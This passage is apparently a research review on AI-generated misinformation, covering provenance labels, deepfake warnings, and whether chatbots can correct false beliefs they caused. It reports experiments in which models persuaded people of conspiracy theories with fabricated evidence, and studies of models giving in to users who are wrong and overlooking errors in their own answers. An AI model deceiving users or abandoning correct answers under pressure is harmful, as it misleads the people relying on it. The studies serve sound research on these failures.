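Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, tested the search route in a simulation published in October. AI models wrote short articles about twelve facts, such as the location of a NASA briefing on Mars in 2015. It took place in Washington, and the false version put it in Houston. In each of five rounds, two writers using the same model received a packet of conflicting accounts, with three false ones for every true one. From the third round, one branch also received its own articles from the previous round, while the other received more outside accounts instead. Liu ran this with four models, which produced 768 articles. AI judges then classified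 them, with these results for the last round:

| Articles in the final round, out of 96 | With outside accounts | With the writers' own earlier articles |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the full false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Contain it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| Endorse it | 22 | 14 |
| Explicitly reject it | 15 | 18 |

Reuse made the full false claim 7.3 percentage points more common (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 13.5). Endorsement fell by 8.3 points, but this may be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a fall of 22.9 to a rise of 6.3). One model, Kimi, accounted for six of the seven additional articles with the false claim. Most articles contained the error anyway, because most of the supplied accounts were false. The simulation is therefore decent evidence that reuse can keep an error in circulation, but weak evidence of how much reuse adds.

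The same loop could affect science, where AI systems now search the literature, propose hypotheses and write papers. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that these systems could amplify the existing bias towards positive results by a factor of 2.18. That figure is the product of three rough assumptions (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2), so it is only an illustration.

### Would deletion work better?

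If a journal deleted a retracted paper, nobody could find it on the journal's site and miss the warning. This would help, because many people and AI tools do miss it. But saved PDFs, summaries and training data would remain. Suppose there are four copies online and only the journal's carries the warning. A reader who opens one at random has a one in four chance of seeing the warning, and no chance once the journal deletes its copy.

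Liu's second experiment gives some idea of what happens when an error is removed from only some of its sources. Liu edited the earlier articles to remove the false detail, for example by changing "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location", and two of the models wrote new articles from them. When the detail stayed in, 35 of 48 new articles in the first run and 36 of 48 in the second contained the false claim without rejecting it. When Liu removed the detail where possible, the count was 36 in both runs. (A second AI judge counted a drop from 38 to 34 in the first run, but no drop in the second.) The outside accounts still contained the error, so the models picked it up again. If a chatbot's answer were the only source of a falsehood, deleting it early could work much better.

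Deletion can also destroy the evidence that anyone withdrew the claim. In Tay's test of the little-known retraction, that evidence allowed the web-searching tools to give a warning. It also helps people find other bad papers. The Feet of Clay Detector looks for articles that cite retracted work, and its author has posted comments on more than 1,700 of them. Mohasel Arjomandi found that journals later retracted 0.27% of papers with one retracted reference, compared with 0.035% of papers with none. This signal is weak, but nobody could use it without a public list of retractions.

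These objections apply mainly to silent deletion. A publisher that follows NISO's practice for removals keeps the title and a notice, which preserves the warning. But readers can no longer check the paper and decide whether the publisher was right.

Another option is to keep the paper on the journal's site, marked as retracted, but leave it out of AI search results, as the research tool Scopus AI appears to do. Tay recommends this as the default, with an optional mode that shows retracted papers with a clear warning. Labenbacher and colleagues also favour excluding or clearly flagging retracted papers in research tools, but think general chatbots should be able to discuss them, since people may have good reasons to ask. Neither approach removes what a model has already learned in training, so Labenbacher and colleagues suggest checking its answers against retraction databases before users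 see them.

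## Do "made with AI" labels reduce belief in false content?

"Made with AI" labels slightly reduce belief in false content, but they also reduce belief in true content. Unlike a Community Note, a provenance label does not indicate whether a claim is true. Even a perfect labelling system would mark an AI-generated illustration in an accurate report of a flood, but not a real photograph of an older flood falsely presented as yesterday's.

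### How platforms find AI content

The simplest way to find out whether content was made with AI is to ask the person who posts it. Several large platforms require users to disclose realistic AI-made content, but people who want to deceive won't disclose it, and some honest people won't either. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, interviewed a creator of finance posts who had used AI to make pictures fit a layout. The creator had not disclosed this, fearing that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past.

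An AI tool can instead attach a record to the file. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), founded in 2021 by six organisations, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The record lists the tool that made the image and any later edits, and has a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. But taking a screenshot of the image creates a new file without the record.

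Watermarks are harder to lose, though editing can still damage them. Google's SynthID watermark works on text, images and audio, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). A platform can use a watermark only if the AI company added one and the platform can read it. Otherwise, the platform needs a detector, a program trained to recognise traces that AI generators leave. Detectors are less reliable on content from generators missing from their training data and on images that platforms have compressed.

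AI labels can also end up on genuine photographs. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when a label wrongly marks their work as AI-generated. Meta renamed its "Made with AI" label "AI info" after users complained about wrong labels.

In *Drowning in AI Slop* (September 2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested how well AI labelling works in practice. They made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Free checking tools could find a hidden signal in 15 of the 17 files, but the platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). Instagram labelled 14 of 17 and X labelled 7 of 17. The platforms also stripped many of the signals, so files downloaded and reposted elsewhere would often carry less evidence of their origin.

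The same researchers examined 400 posts they found by searching for words such as "flood" and "war". They identified 43 deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or videos), of which only 14 (33%) had a platform's label. The sample is small, and they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

### "AI-generated" or "misleading"

A platform can also label content for the harm it might do. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared these harm labels with process labels, which describe how content was made. Its two experiments showed 7,579 Americans a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image.

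In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for "false" and 0.27 for "manipulated". If beliefs follow a bell curve, about 56% of people who saw the "AI-generated" label and about 61% of those who saw "manipulated" believed the claim less than the average person who saw no label. In the second experiment, a label stating that AI had generated the image and that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

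The plain AI label had almost no effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. The other labels reduced sharing and liking in the first experiment, but the effects were weaker in the second.

Every image in these experiments was misleading, so a label that made people doubt everything would have looked like a success. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, also tested true headlines. In their first experiment, nearly 2,000 Americans rated 16 headlines for accuracy or for how willing they were to share them. Half the headlines were true, and ChatGPT had written eight of the 16. An AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a "false" label. The AI label lowered ratings for both true and false headlines, including those written by people.

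Their second experiment suggests why. The AI label reduced belief when participants got no explanation of it or read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, but not when they read that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. Apparently people assume the label means that AI did everything unless they are told otherwise. Altay and Gilardi therefore recommend labelling false AI content as false, since a label that mentions only AI has a weaker effect and also affects harmless content.

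Before a platform can label content as false, someone has to establish that it is false. A process label such as "made with AI" requires no such judgment, so a platform can apply it as soon as a file arrives, whereas the median Community Note in the study by Chuai and colleagues took 18 hours. Process labels also avoid the objection to Singapore's law that a minister decides what is true. These advantages may justify a label with a small effect, provided that its side effects are even smaller.

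### Do labels make AI text less persuasive?

A label can lower trust in a text without changing readers' opinions of its subject. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, a policy of paying everyone a regular sum. For about half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. Support for the policy was almost the same in both groups.

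Everyone read some version of the article, so the experiment can't show whether it persuaded anyone, and we can't conclude that it stayed just as persuasive with a label. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) cites a little more evidence: one study in which warnings did not significantly weaken political messages tailored to the reader, and another in which warnings did not significantly change how far people followed a language model's moral advice.

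The drop in perceived accuracy may not last. In Wang's experiment, it was much smaller among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. That experiment took place in mid-2024, when many people in Britain had barely heard of the technology, and the experiments on headlines and misleading images date from 2023. People who now use chatbots every day may react less to the label, whether the content is true or false.

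### A fake confession with a warning

Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether a deepfake still influences people who know that it is one. Their first experiment had 175 American participants. One group read a warning that the video they were about to see had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", then watched a one-minute deepfake of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting that he had taken a bribe. The other group got no warning and saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

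The average was −0.40 for people who couldn't hear the confession and 0.87 for those who had watched the deepfake with a warning. The warned group also thought Carter less suitable for public office. Some of them may not have believed the warning, but the 52 who said the video was a deepfake also averaged 0.87, and 28 of them gave its content as a reason for thinking him guilty.

The second experiment, with 275 Americans, added a genuine video of an actor playing Carter. It also added groups that got no warning, or only a generic reminder that deepfakes exist. These were the average ratings of guilt:

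| Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Genuine confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Confession inaudible | −0.29 | – | – |

Without a warning, the fake confession raised the average by 2.43 points, from −0.29 to 2.14. The specific warning brought it back down by 1.52 points, so the share of the video's effect that it removed was

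$$\frac{2.14 - 0.62}{2.14 - (-0.29)} = \frac{1.52}{2.43} \approx 63\%$$

This is a rough figure, because each group had only 34 to 48 people.

The generic warning did about as well, removing 58%. This is surprising because general warnings had little effect in the experiments on written falsehoods. Its placement just before the only video people had to judge may have helped. However, the warning did not make people more likely to say that the video was fake, and it also weakened the effect of the genuine confession, from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings because such warnings may teach people to distrust all video.

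In the third experiment, 223 people in the United Kingdom watched a fictional vegan influencer confess that someone had seen her eating a burger. The average guilt rating was 1.04 for a deepfake with a specific warning, compared with 2.00 for a genuine video without one. This experiment had no inaudible version, so it can't show what share of the effect the warning removed. But 28 of the 50 people who received the warning (56%) still thought she was guilty because of the video, compared with 49 of the 56 (87.5%) who saw the deepfake without a warning.

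The main weakness of all three experiments is that the people and their misdeeds were fictional. Some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story they had to judge, much as film viewers consider a villain guilty even though the actor is innocent. Nothing in the participants' written explanations suggested this, but Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule it out.

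### Does it help to discredit the witness?

Both researchers worked on a larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), which also used a fictional case. They ran two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a woman claimed to have seen a local politician at the wheel.

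In the first experiment, the researchers gave the woman either a British or an Indian accent. She was more credible with the Indian accent, possibly because British listeners notice artificial speech more easily in a familiar accent. The researchers had expected prejudice to have the opposite effect. In the second experiment, a voice-over introduced her as either a respected doctor or a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions.

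In both experiments, the warning and the attack on the witness's character each made people less sure of the politician's guilt. The warning made less difference if the witness already had a bad reputation, and both together removed only about half of the effect that the video had with a respected witness and no warning. In real life, such an attack would also be unfair to the person in the deepfake, who never made the accusation.

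Spearing and colleagues suggest that the accusation lingered because participants had no other explanation of who was driving. Readers of the warehouse fire story had the same kind of gap when they learned that the closet was empty. A correction notice could fill the gap by naming the real driver, if the police had found one, but a provenance label can't because it is only about the video.

The problem may not be limited to deepfakes. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies and found no conclusive evidence that deepfakes influence people more than other misinformation does. Many of the experiments had no comparison, such as a written version of the same falsehood.

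### True claims doubted, unlabelled falsehoods believed

To measure the side effects of labels, researchers have to vary both the truth of a claim and the origin of its picture. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each participant judged whether 24 posts were true, six of each kind in the table below. One group saw no labels, and a second saw a label on every AI-generated image. The last group saw labelling that was wrong on a third of the posts.

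The intended benefit was small. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it did not. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model imply roughly these rates for a typical person and post, with the two labelled groups combined:

| Post | Correct judgements, no labels in use | Correct judgements, labels in use |
|---|---|---|
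| False claim, AI image | 84% | 86% |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 40% |
| False claim, human-made image | 72% | 68% |
| True claim, human-made image | 35% | 36% |

The last difference is probably due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant. The rates for true claims are low because participants were suspicious of most posts, with or without labels. Labels made people doubt true claims with AI images. They also raised the share of people who believed false claims with human-made images from about 28% to 32%. Overall, labels made people very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

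The extra belief in unlabelled falsehoods resembles the implied truth effect, which Pennycook and colleagues found with fact-checkers' warnings. If some false posts carry a warning, people may assume the rest have passed a check. Alternatively, AI labels may direct suspicion towards AI and away from older tricks, such as a real photograph with a false caption. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi did not find this effect with headlines, so it may depend on the medium.

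Whether labels do more good than harm therefore depends on the mix of posts people see. Judging by the table, labels would improve the average judgement of posts with AI images only if false ones outnumbered true ones by at least two to one. That calculation ignores the additional harm from false posts with real photographs. It also treats every mistake as equally serious, though a platform might reasonably accept some extra doubt about harmless posts to make people less likely to believe a fake that could start a riot. If honest publishers use more AI images, labels will do more harm relative to good, unless people also stop taking them as a sign that a post is false.

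If platforms label only a third of the deepfakes about wars and floods, the other two thirds could seem more believable because they have no label, which is called the implied truth effect. In Höltervennhoff's experiment, people kept relying on labels even when many were wrong. About three quarters of participants who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms.

A wrong label can also discredit genuine evidence. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, attaching the specific warning to the genuine confession reduced the average rating of guilt from 2.18 to 1.29. A politician caught on camera could benefit from this by claiming the recording is fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Viewers may have no way to tell that a label is wrong. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) reports no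 clear difference between 30 people's brain responses to AI-generated and real faces, and concludes that the face itself gave viewers little basis for rejecting a wrong label.

More informative labels might reduce these problems. LeeYouk built an experimental social media feed in which creators state what they used AI for and mark the parts of the picture it changed. In a small study, the 15 viewers became more aware of partial edits, but approving of a disclosure didn't consistently lead them to trust the content. YouTube has tried labelling authentic footage instead, with a "captured with a camera" notice for videos whose signed record confirms it. This helps viewers recognise authentic footage, although someone can still describe it falsely.

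### Where the law requires labels

The EU, China, India and California have labeling laws in force. These laws mainly concern whether AI made the content, so they require process labels even on content that misleads nobody.

In the EU, the labelling rules in Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. They require visible labels on deepfakes, and they require providers of AI generators to put machine-readable marks in everything their systems produce. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The law exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, and Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this could cover a large share of social media users. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one measure very large platforms can take against serious risks, but does not strictly require it.

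China's labeling rules, in force since September 2025, apply to both AI companies and the platforms that carry their output. India has required labels on realistic synthetic media since February 2026. California's AI Transparency Act requires the AI companies it covers to embed hidden marks in images, video and audio, and to offer users a visible label.

Singapore has no such requirement. On 5 August 2026 an MP asked whether the government had considered one similar to Article 50. MDDI (2026) replied that it would follow developments abroad and the progress of watermarking and provenance standards, then assess whether to make them mandatory. Waiting is defensible while platforms miss or strip so many of the existing marks. Better technology would mean fewer missing and wrong labels, but people could still doubt a true story because its picture is correctly labelled as AI-generated.

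## Can an AI system undo a false belief it has caused?

An AI system can undo a false belief it has caused, at least if the person reads the correction straight away. Two experiments from 2026 tested this directly, but neither shows that the improvement lasts or that a correction sent weeks later would work as well. In both, the researchers planned the falsehoods themselves, so nobody had to discover them.

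### Arguing for a conspiracy theory, then against it

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. Half of them then chatted with a model that argued for the theory, and half with one that argued against it. The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In both studies, the model was allowed to invent evidence.

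People who had heard the case for the theory then got a correction in two steps. First, they read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information and confirmed that they understood this. Then they talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which was given the whole earlier conversation, including the instructions to mislead, and told to rebut each false claim. Afterwards, they rated the theory a third time.

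| Change in belief, in points out of 100 | Study 1 (1,092 people) | Study 2 (814 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After the model argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| After the correction, compared with just before it | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| After the correction, compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| Other group: after the model argued against the theory | −12.1 | −12.9 |

(The numbers of people cover both groups. The first two rows don't add up exactly to the third because the researchers estimated them in slightly different ways.)

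One participant in the second study began 49% confident that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued that the claim was true, using fabricated evidence, and fell to 10% after the correction.

People whom the model had misled and then corrected ended up, on average, believing the theory less than they had at the start, which is unusually good for a correction. But their belief fell by only 3 to 6 points, compared with 12 or 13 points among people who heard only the case against the theory. The false conversation may therefore have had a remaining effect of 6 to 10 points. This estimate is rough because the correcting model was asked to rebut particular claims, not to make the best case against the theory.

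The experiment also can't show how long the correction lasts, because the final rating came immediately after it. Longer follow-up is feasible, since *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) surveyed 872 believers again roughly a month after an experiment with debunking conversations. A 2024 experiment gives some reason for optimism, because its AI conversations durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But people had not picked up those beliefs from the AI.

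There was no comparison group of people whom the model misled and nobody corrected, so some of the fall might have happened anyway once people had a moment to think. The written warning may also have caused much of the fall. Learning that an AI has probably fabricated its evidence is a good reason to discount everything it told you, but an ordinary chatbot error isn't.

A fourth study used newer models and 1,272 people. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow its instructions, argued against the theories and lowered belief by 14 points. Corrections from GPT-4o again reversed the increases, so an older model could undo the persuasion of newer ones. This time, people who had heard the case against their theory also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed down. This suggests that people don't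 simply reject whatever the previous AI told them.

Rebutting false claims may not be enough when true claims misled people. In the third study, GPT-4o was instructed to use only accurate arguments, but it still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points by picking suggestive facts and leaving out context. A correction would then have to supply the missing context. ChatGPT's answer about bromide may have been a similar case, if it got the chemistry right but didn't mention that bromide is toxic.

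### What makes an AI correction persuasive

*Just the Facts* (2026) tested what mattered when an AI talked people out of conspiracy theories, and facts seemed to matter most. The effect was much weaker when the AI tried to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Whether the AI was instructed to persuade, and whether people knew in advance that it would try, made no detectable difference. Conversations with about half as much AI text (588 words instead of 1,226) worked about as well. A company's correction therefore doesn't need to be written to persuade, though 588 words is still far longer than a typical notification.

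Tone also matters somewhat. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, showed 304 people AI answers that varied in detail and confidence. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident answers were less likely to make people switch sides. When the AI sounded unsure, people were more likely to move in the opposite direction from its answer, often because they had misread which side the answer supported. A correction that hedges too much could have the same effect.

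### A chatbot that admits its mistake

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew gave them false health information, such as the claim that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page.

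| Source of the correction | Fall in belief (7-point scale) | Drew's trustworthiness, out of 7 | Drew's expertise, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Expert chatbot | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The differences in belief were not statistically significant. Drew's advantage in trustworthiness and expertise after correcting itself was.

The study was too small to show that the three corrections worked equally well. Even with all 120 people, it could reliably detect only medium or larger differences, and its reported statistics imply that the analysis included only about 102. A rough calculation from those statistics puts the true difference between Drew and the expert anywhere from 1.1 points in the expert's favour to 0.6 points in Drew's.

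There was also no uncorrected group, so we don't know how much of the fall the corrections caused. In the Irish debriefing experiment, most of the fall in belief also occurred for stories that nobody had corrected. Still, second thoughts alone are unlikely to explain a fall of nearly three points on a 7-point scale, where the largest possible fall is six.

The result on trust is firmer, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. People rated Drew's credibility only once, at the end, so Drew may have kept their trust or just lost less of it. In the other two groups, Drew never acknowledged the error. Perhaps people valued the admission, in which case a web page with the facts and a brief apology from Drew might have done just as well.

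Sen and Lee also found that people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their minds more, but only when Drew delivered the correction. The correlation was 0.38 among about 34 people, which is weak evidence. If the finding is replicated, a correction from the chatbot itself would suit its regular users best.

### What a later message might lose

People in these experiments had to go through the correction within minutes of the error, whereas a user who gets a message three weeks later can ignore it. If such a message lowered belief by the full 19.2 points among people who read it, but only one in four did, the average fall would be 4.8 points, about a third of the increase the model had caused in the first study.

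Users who do read the message may also benefit less than the participants did. The participants still remembered the false conversation, but after three weeks a user may have forgotten it, or may remember the claim but not its source. The message would therefore have to restate the question and the wrong answer before correcting it. By then the user may have acted on the answer, passed it on, or thought of new reasons to believe it. The participants could also raise objections and get replies. A notification can't offer that by itself, but it could open a chat where the user can ask questions.

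A late correction may still work. In the warehouse fire experiments, late corrections worked about as well as immediate ones, although the delay was only a few minutes. The false belief might also fade by itself, leaving less to correct. Costello and colleagues didn't measure this either, because they corrected everyone the model had misled before letting them leave.

### Is it good if users keep trusting the chatbot?

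Sen and Lee treat the extra trust after self-correction as a benefit, and much of the field seems to agree. *AI Apology*, a 2024 review, reports that regaining trust is both the most common reason for studying apologies by AI systems and the outcome researchers measure most often.

Keeping users' trust after an error has some benefits. Someone who gives up on a chatbot after one mistake may also ignore its good answers and later corrections. Companies will also be more willing to send corrections if admitting an error doesn't drive customers away. But trust also makes people easier to mislead. In the conspiracy experiments, people with more trust in AI moved further in whichever direction the model argued. After the first conversation, trust in AI had risen by 0.52 points on a 7-point scale among people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 among those who heard the case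 against it.

How much people trust a chatbot should depend on how often it is right, and a single correction is poor evidence of that. One participant in Sen and Lee's experiment wrote, "Knowing he can correct misinformation makes me more confident in Drew". This was a sensible conclusion, but Drew had not found the mistake; the researchers had planned both the error and the correction. Real users could be misled in the same way if a company's staff found an error and the chatbot delivered the correction as if it had found the error itself.

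Some loss of trust is healthy. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that after people encountered hallucinations (answers a model has made up), trust was unchanged for 49%, slightly lower for 20% and much lower for 31%. Some people in the last group had not known about hallucinations and probably lost trust when the survey showed them an example. Others had learned to trust a chatbot with some questions but not with important ones outside their own knowledge. This selective trust is more useful than a general rise or fall in trust, and a correction could encourage it by listing similar questions the chatbot often gets wrong.

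There is less evidence that apologies help. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared formulaic, empathetic and explanatory apologies from a chatbot. People's preferences depended on the mistake and on their own traits, and some found the replies too long. The experiment had no group without an apology, so it can't show whether people would have preferred the right answer alone.

People who rely on AI to correct them may also get worse at spotting falsehoods themselves. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested this over four weeks in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. In three sessions, 67 people judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or AI-made fakes, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. The discussion raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But when people then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than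 in week 0, and nearly all of the decline was in spotting fakes.

This result is weak evidence of lasting harm, because nobody did the same task without AI and people may have been tired by the end of a session. When they judged items at the start of each session, before using the chatbot, their accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that people didn't learn much. Someone who has received ten good corrections probably won't be much better at noticing the eleventh error without help. Staying alert may even become harder, since the share of people's messages that agreed with the chatbot rose from 20.9% to 28.5% during the study.

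On balance, keeping users' trust is a benefit if the company has found and fixed the cause of the error. If the chatbot is likely to make the same kind of mistake again, a correction is incomplete unless it also makes users trust the chatbot less.

### Can a model find its own errors?

Someone or something has to notice an error before it can be corrected. Drew's corrections were planned, and the GPT-4o that corrected the conspiracy theories had the instructions to mislead in its context. Those instructions were a very strong hint, which an ordinary wrong answer doesn't contain.

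Models tend to overlook errors in their own answers that they would correct in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, then checked whether the model still reached the right result. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and defines it as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's own answer}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

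Across 14 open models, the average blind spot was 64.5%. At that rate, a model that solved 80 of 100 problems when the error came from the user would solve only about 28 when the same error was in its own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the blind spot, so the models could often correct their own errors but didn't start doing so unprompted.

None of those models had the training in step-by-step reasoning that is now common. Reasoning models learn from examples that contain far more self-correction, so their blind spots are probably smaller. Training can also help with errors that come from users. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) put false equations into maths questions that older models could otherwise answer. Even when told to correct the equations, the models did so less than half the time. Extra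 training on examples of early correction raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on such questions from 85.6% to 95.7%.

Another option is to give the answer to a fresh copy of the model, which will treat it as someone else's work. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this kind of review, partly because models that try to correct themselves in the same session sometimes turn right answers into wrong ones. A company could run such checks on old answers without involving the user.

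A model probably won't find most of its real mistakes by taking a fresh look at its answers. When Tsui showed models their own real errors as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8%. A model that gives a wrong answer because it has learned something false will often approve the same answer when it sees it again. Checking against an outside source, or asking a different model or a person, is more promising. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) tracked errors in mixed teams of people and AI agents, and found that the same participant made, noticed and fixed the error in only 7 to 13% of corrections.

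### When a user objects

Users can also point out errors, but models sometimes give in to users who are wrong. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested how small Qwen and Llama models responded when users challenged their answers. The Qwen model abandoned 41.8% of its right answers but replaced only 12.5% of its wrong answers with right ones, and the Llama model did about the same. At those rates, challenging the Qwen model does more good than harm only if at least 77% of the challenged answers are wrong.

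Larger models vary a great deal in how they respond to objections. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured this in eleven leading models and tested six of them on arithmetic, where it is clear who is right. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it dropped wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and mostly changed its answer without showing any working.

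A user who objects sees a new answer in either case, and may take it for a correction. Visible working is a useful clue to whether the new answer is right. When Sonnet showed its calculations after an objection, it reached the right answer 85 to 94% of the time, depending on how the objection was worded. For questions about health or law, where there is no calculation to redo, the equivalent would be to look up a source and show it to the user.

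These results also affect how a company should handle complaints. When a model retracts an answer because one user objected, sending a correction to everyone who received that answer would sometimes replace a true answer with a false one.

### When the correction is wrong

A wrong correction can do as much harm as a correct one does good. In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a system in which AI agents look up evidence, debate whether a claim is true and reach a verdict. It correctly judged 78% of 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, but it called about a quarter of the true claims false. The researchers then asked 200 people to judge some of the claims, with or without explanations from the AI system and from Snopes.

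| Share of people's judgements that were correct | No explanation | AI only | Snopes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims that the AI called false | 63.6% | 80.4% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| True claims that the AI called false | 68.8% | 52.0% | 82.8% | 75.6% |
| False claims that the AI called true | 59.6% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 68.0% |

Participants' accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points when the AI correctly rejected a false claim and fell by the same amount when it wrongly rejected a true one. The accurate Snopes article helped people who saw both explanations, but less than it helped those who saw it alone. All participants knew that some explanations might be AI-generated and unreliable, so the usual general warning didn't protect them. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only 25 people.

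A company should therefore have good evidence of an error before it tells thousands of people that an earlier answer was false. It needs less evidence to recheck an answer or fix the model. If it suspects a dangerous error but can't yet confirm it, it could say so and advise people not to act on the answer until they have checked with someone qualified. Such a message might have been enough for the man who was taking bromide.

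## Can corrections reach the people who got a false answer?

Follow-up messages could reach many of the people who got a false answer, but a single message would probably miss most of them. No AI company appears to have written to individual users to say that an earlier answer was wrong, though a small mailing could have gone unreported. The best evidence comes from product recalls and from Facebook, which notified users about COVID-19 falsehoods in 2020.

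### From a complaint to a message

Suppose a hospital tells an AI company that the company's chatbot has been recommending sodium bromide as a substitute for table salt. (The company might also learn of an error from a user, a journalist or its own tests.) The company's staff would first have to confirm that the advice is wrong. A toxicologist could do this in minutes, but many errors take much longer.

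The company would then search its stored conversations for the same advice. Searching for the words "sodium bromide" would miss some bad answers and catch some good ones, as an output filter for those words would. A language model would therefore have to read each conversation and judge what the chatbot had advised. To save money, a simpler program could first pick out the conversations that mention salt or bromide.

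Not everyone who got a false answer needs a correction. Someone who asked out of curiosity is in less danger than someone who asked for a shopping list and may buy what is on it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees recalls of household products, sorts hazards into classes that guide how widely a company must publicise a recall. According to GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), an audit for Congress, class A includes products likely to cause death or grievous injury, while in class C a serious injury is possible but unlikely. An AI company could send emails and reminders for class A errors, put a note in the chat for class C errors, and do nothing about a wrong release date for a film.

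The message should remind people what they asked and tell them what to do now. It could say, "In March you asked what could replace chloride in your diet, and our chatbot suggested sodium bromide. Do not eat sodium bromide. It is poisonous. If you have been taking it, stop and see a doctor today. Your body needs chloride, so don't try to replace it."

Blunt wording helps get people to act on a notice. Takata air bags could explode and send shrapnel into the car, but many owners of recalled vehicles thought the air bags might fail to inflate. *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), a study by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reports that words such as "kill" and "explode" were better at getting owners to act than "defective" or "faulty".

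A correction shown in the chatbot's app reaches only users who come back. An email can reach the others, but if it mentions the user's question, it may reveal a health worry to someone who shares the inbox. The email could say only that an important safety correction is waiting in the app, but people may ignore such a vague message.

Finally, the company should check that people have read the message, perhaps by asking them to tap a button, and try again if they haven't. Similarly, some new cars already show a recall notice on the dashboard screen when the driver starts the car, and show it again every seven days until the driver dismisses it.

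### How many people would the message reach?

In this invented example, 100,000 people receive the bromide advice:

| Stage | Share who get through | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Received the false answer | – | 100,000 |
| The company still has the conversation | 80% | 80,000 |
| The search finds it | 90% | 72,000 |
| The message arrives | 95% | 68,400 |
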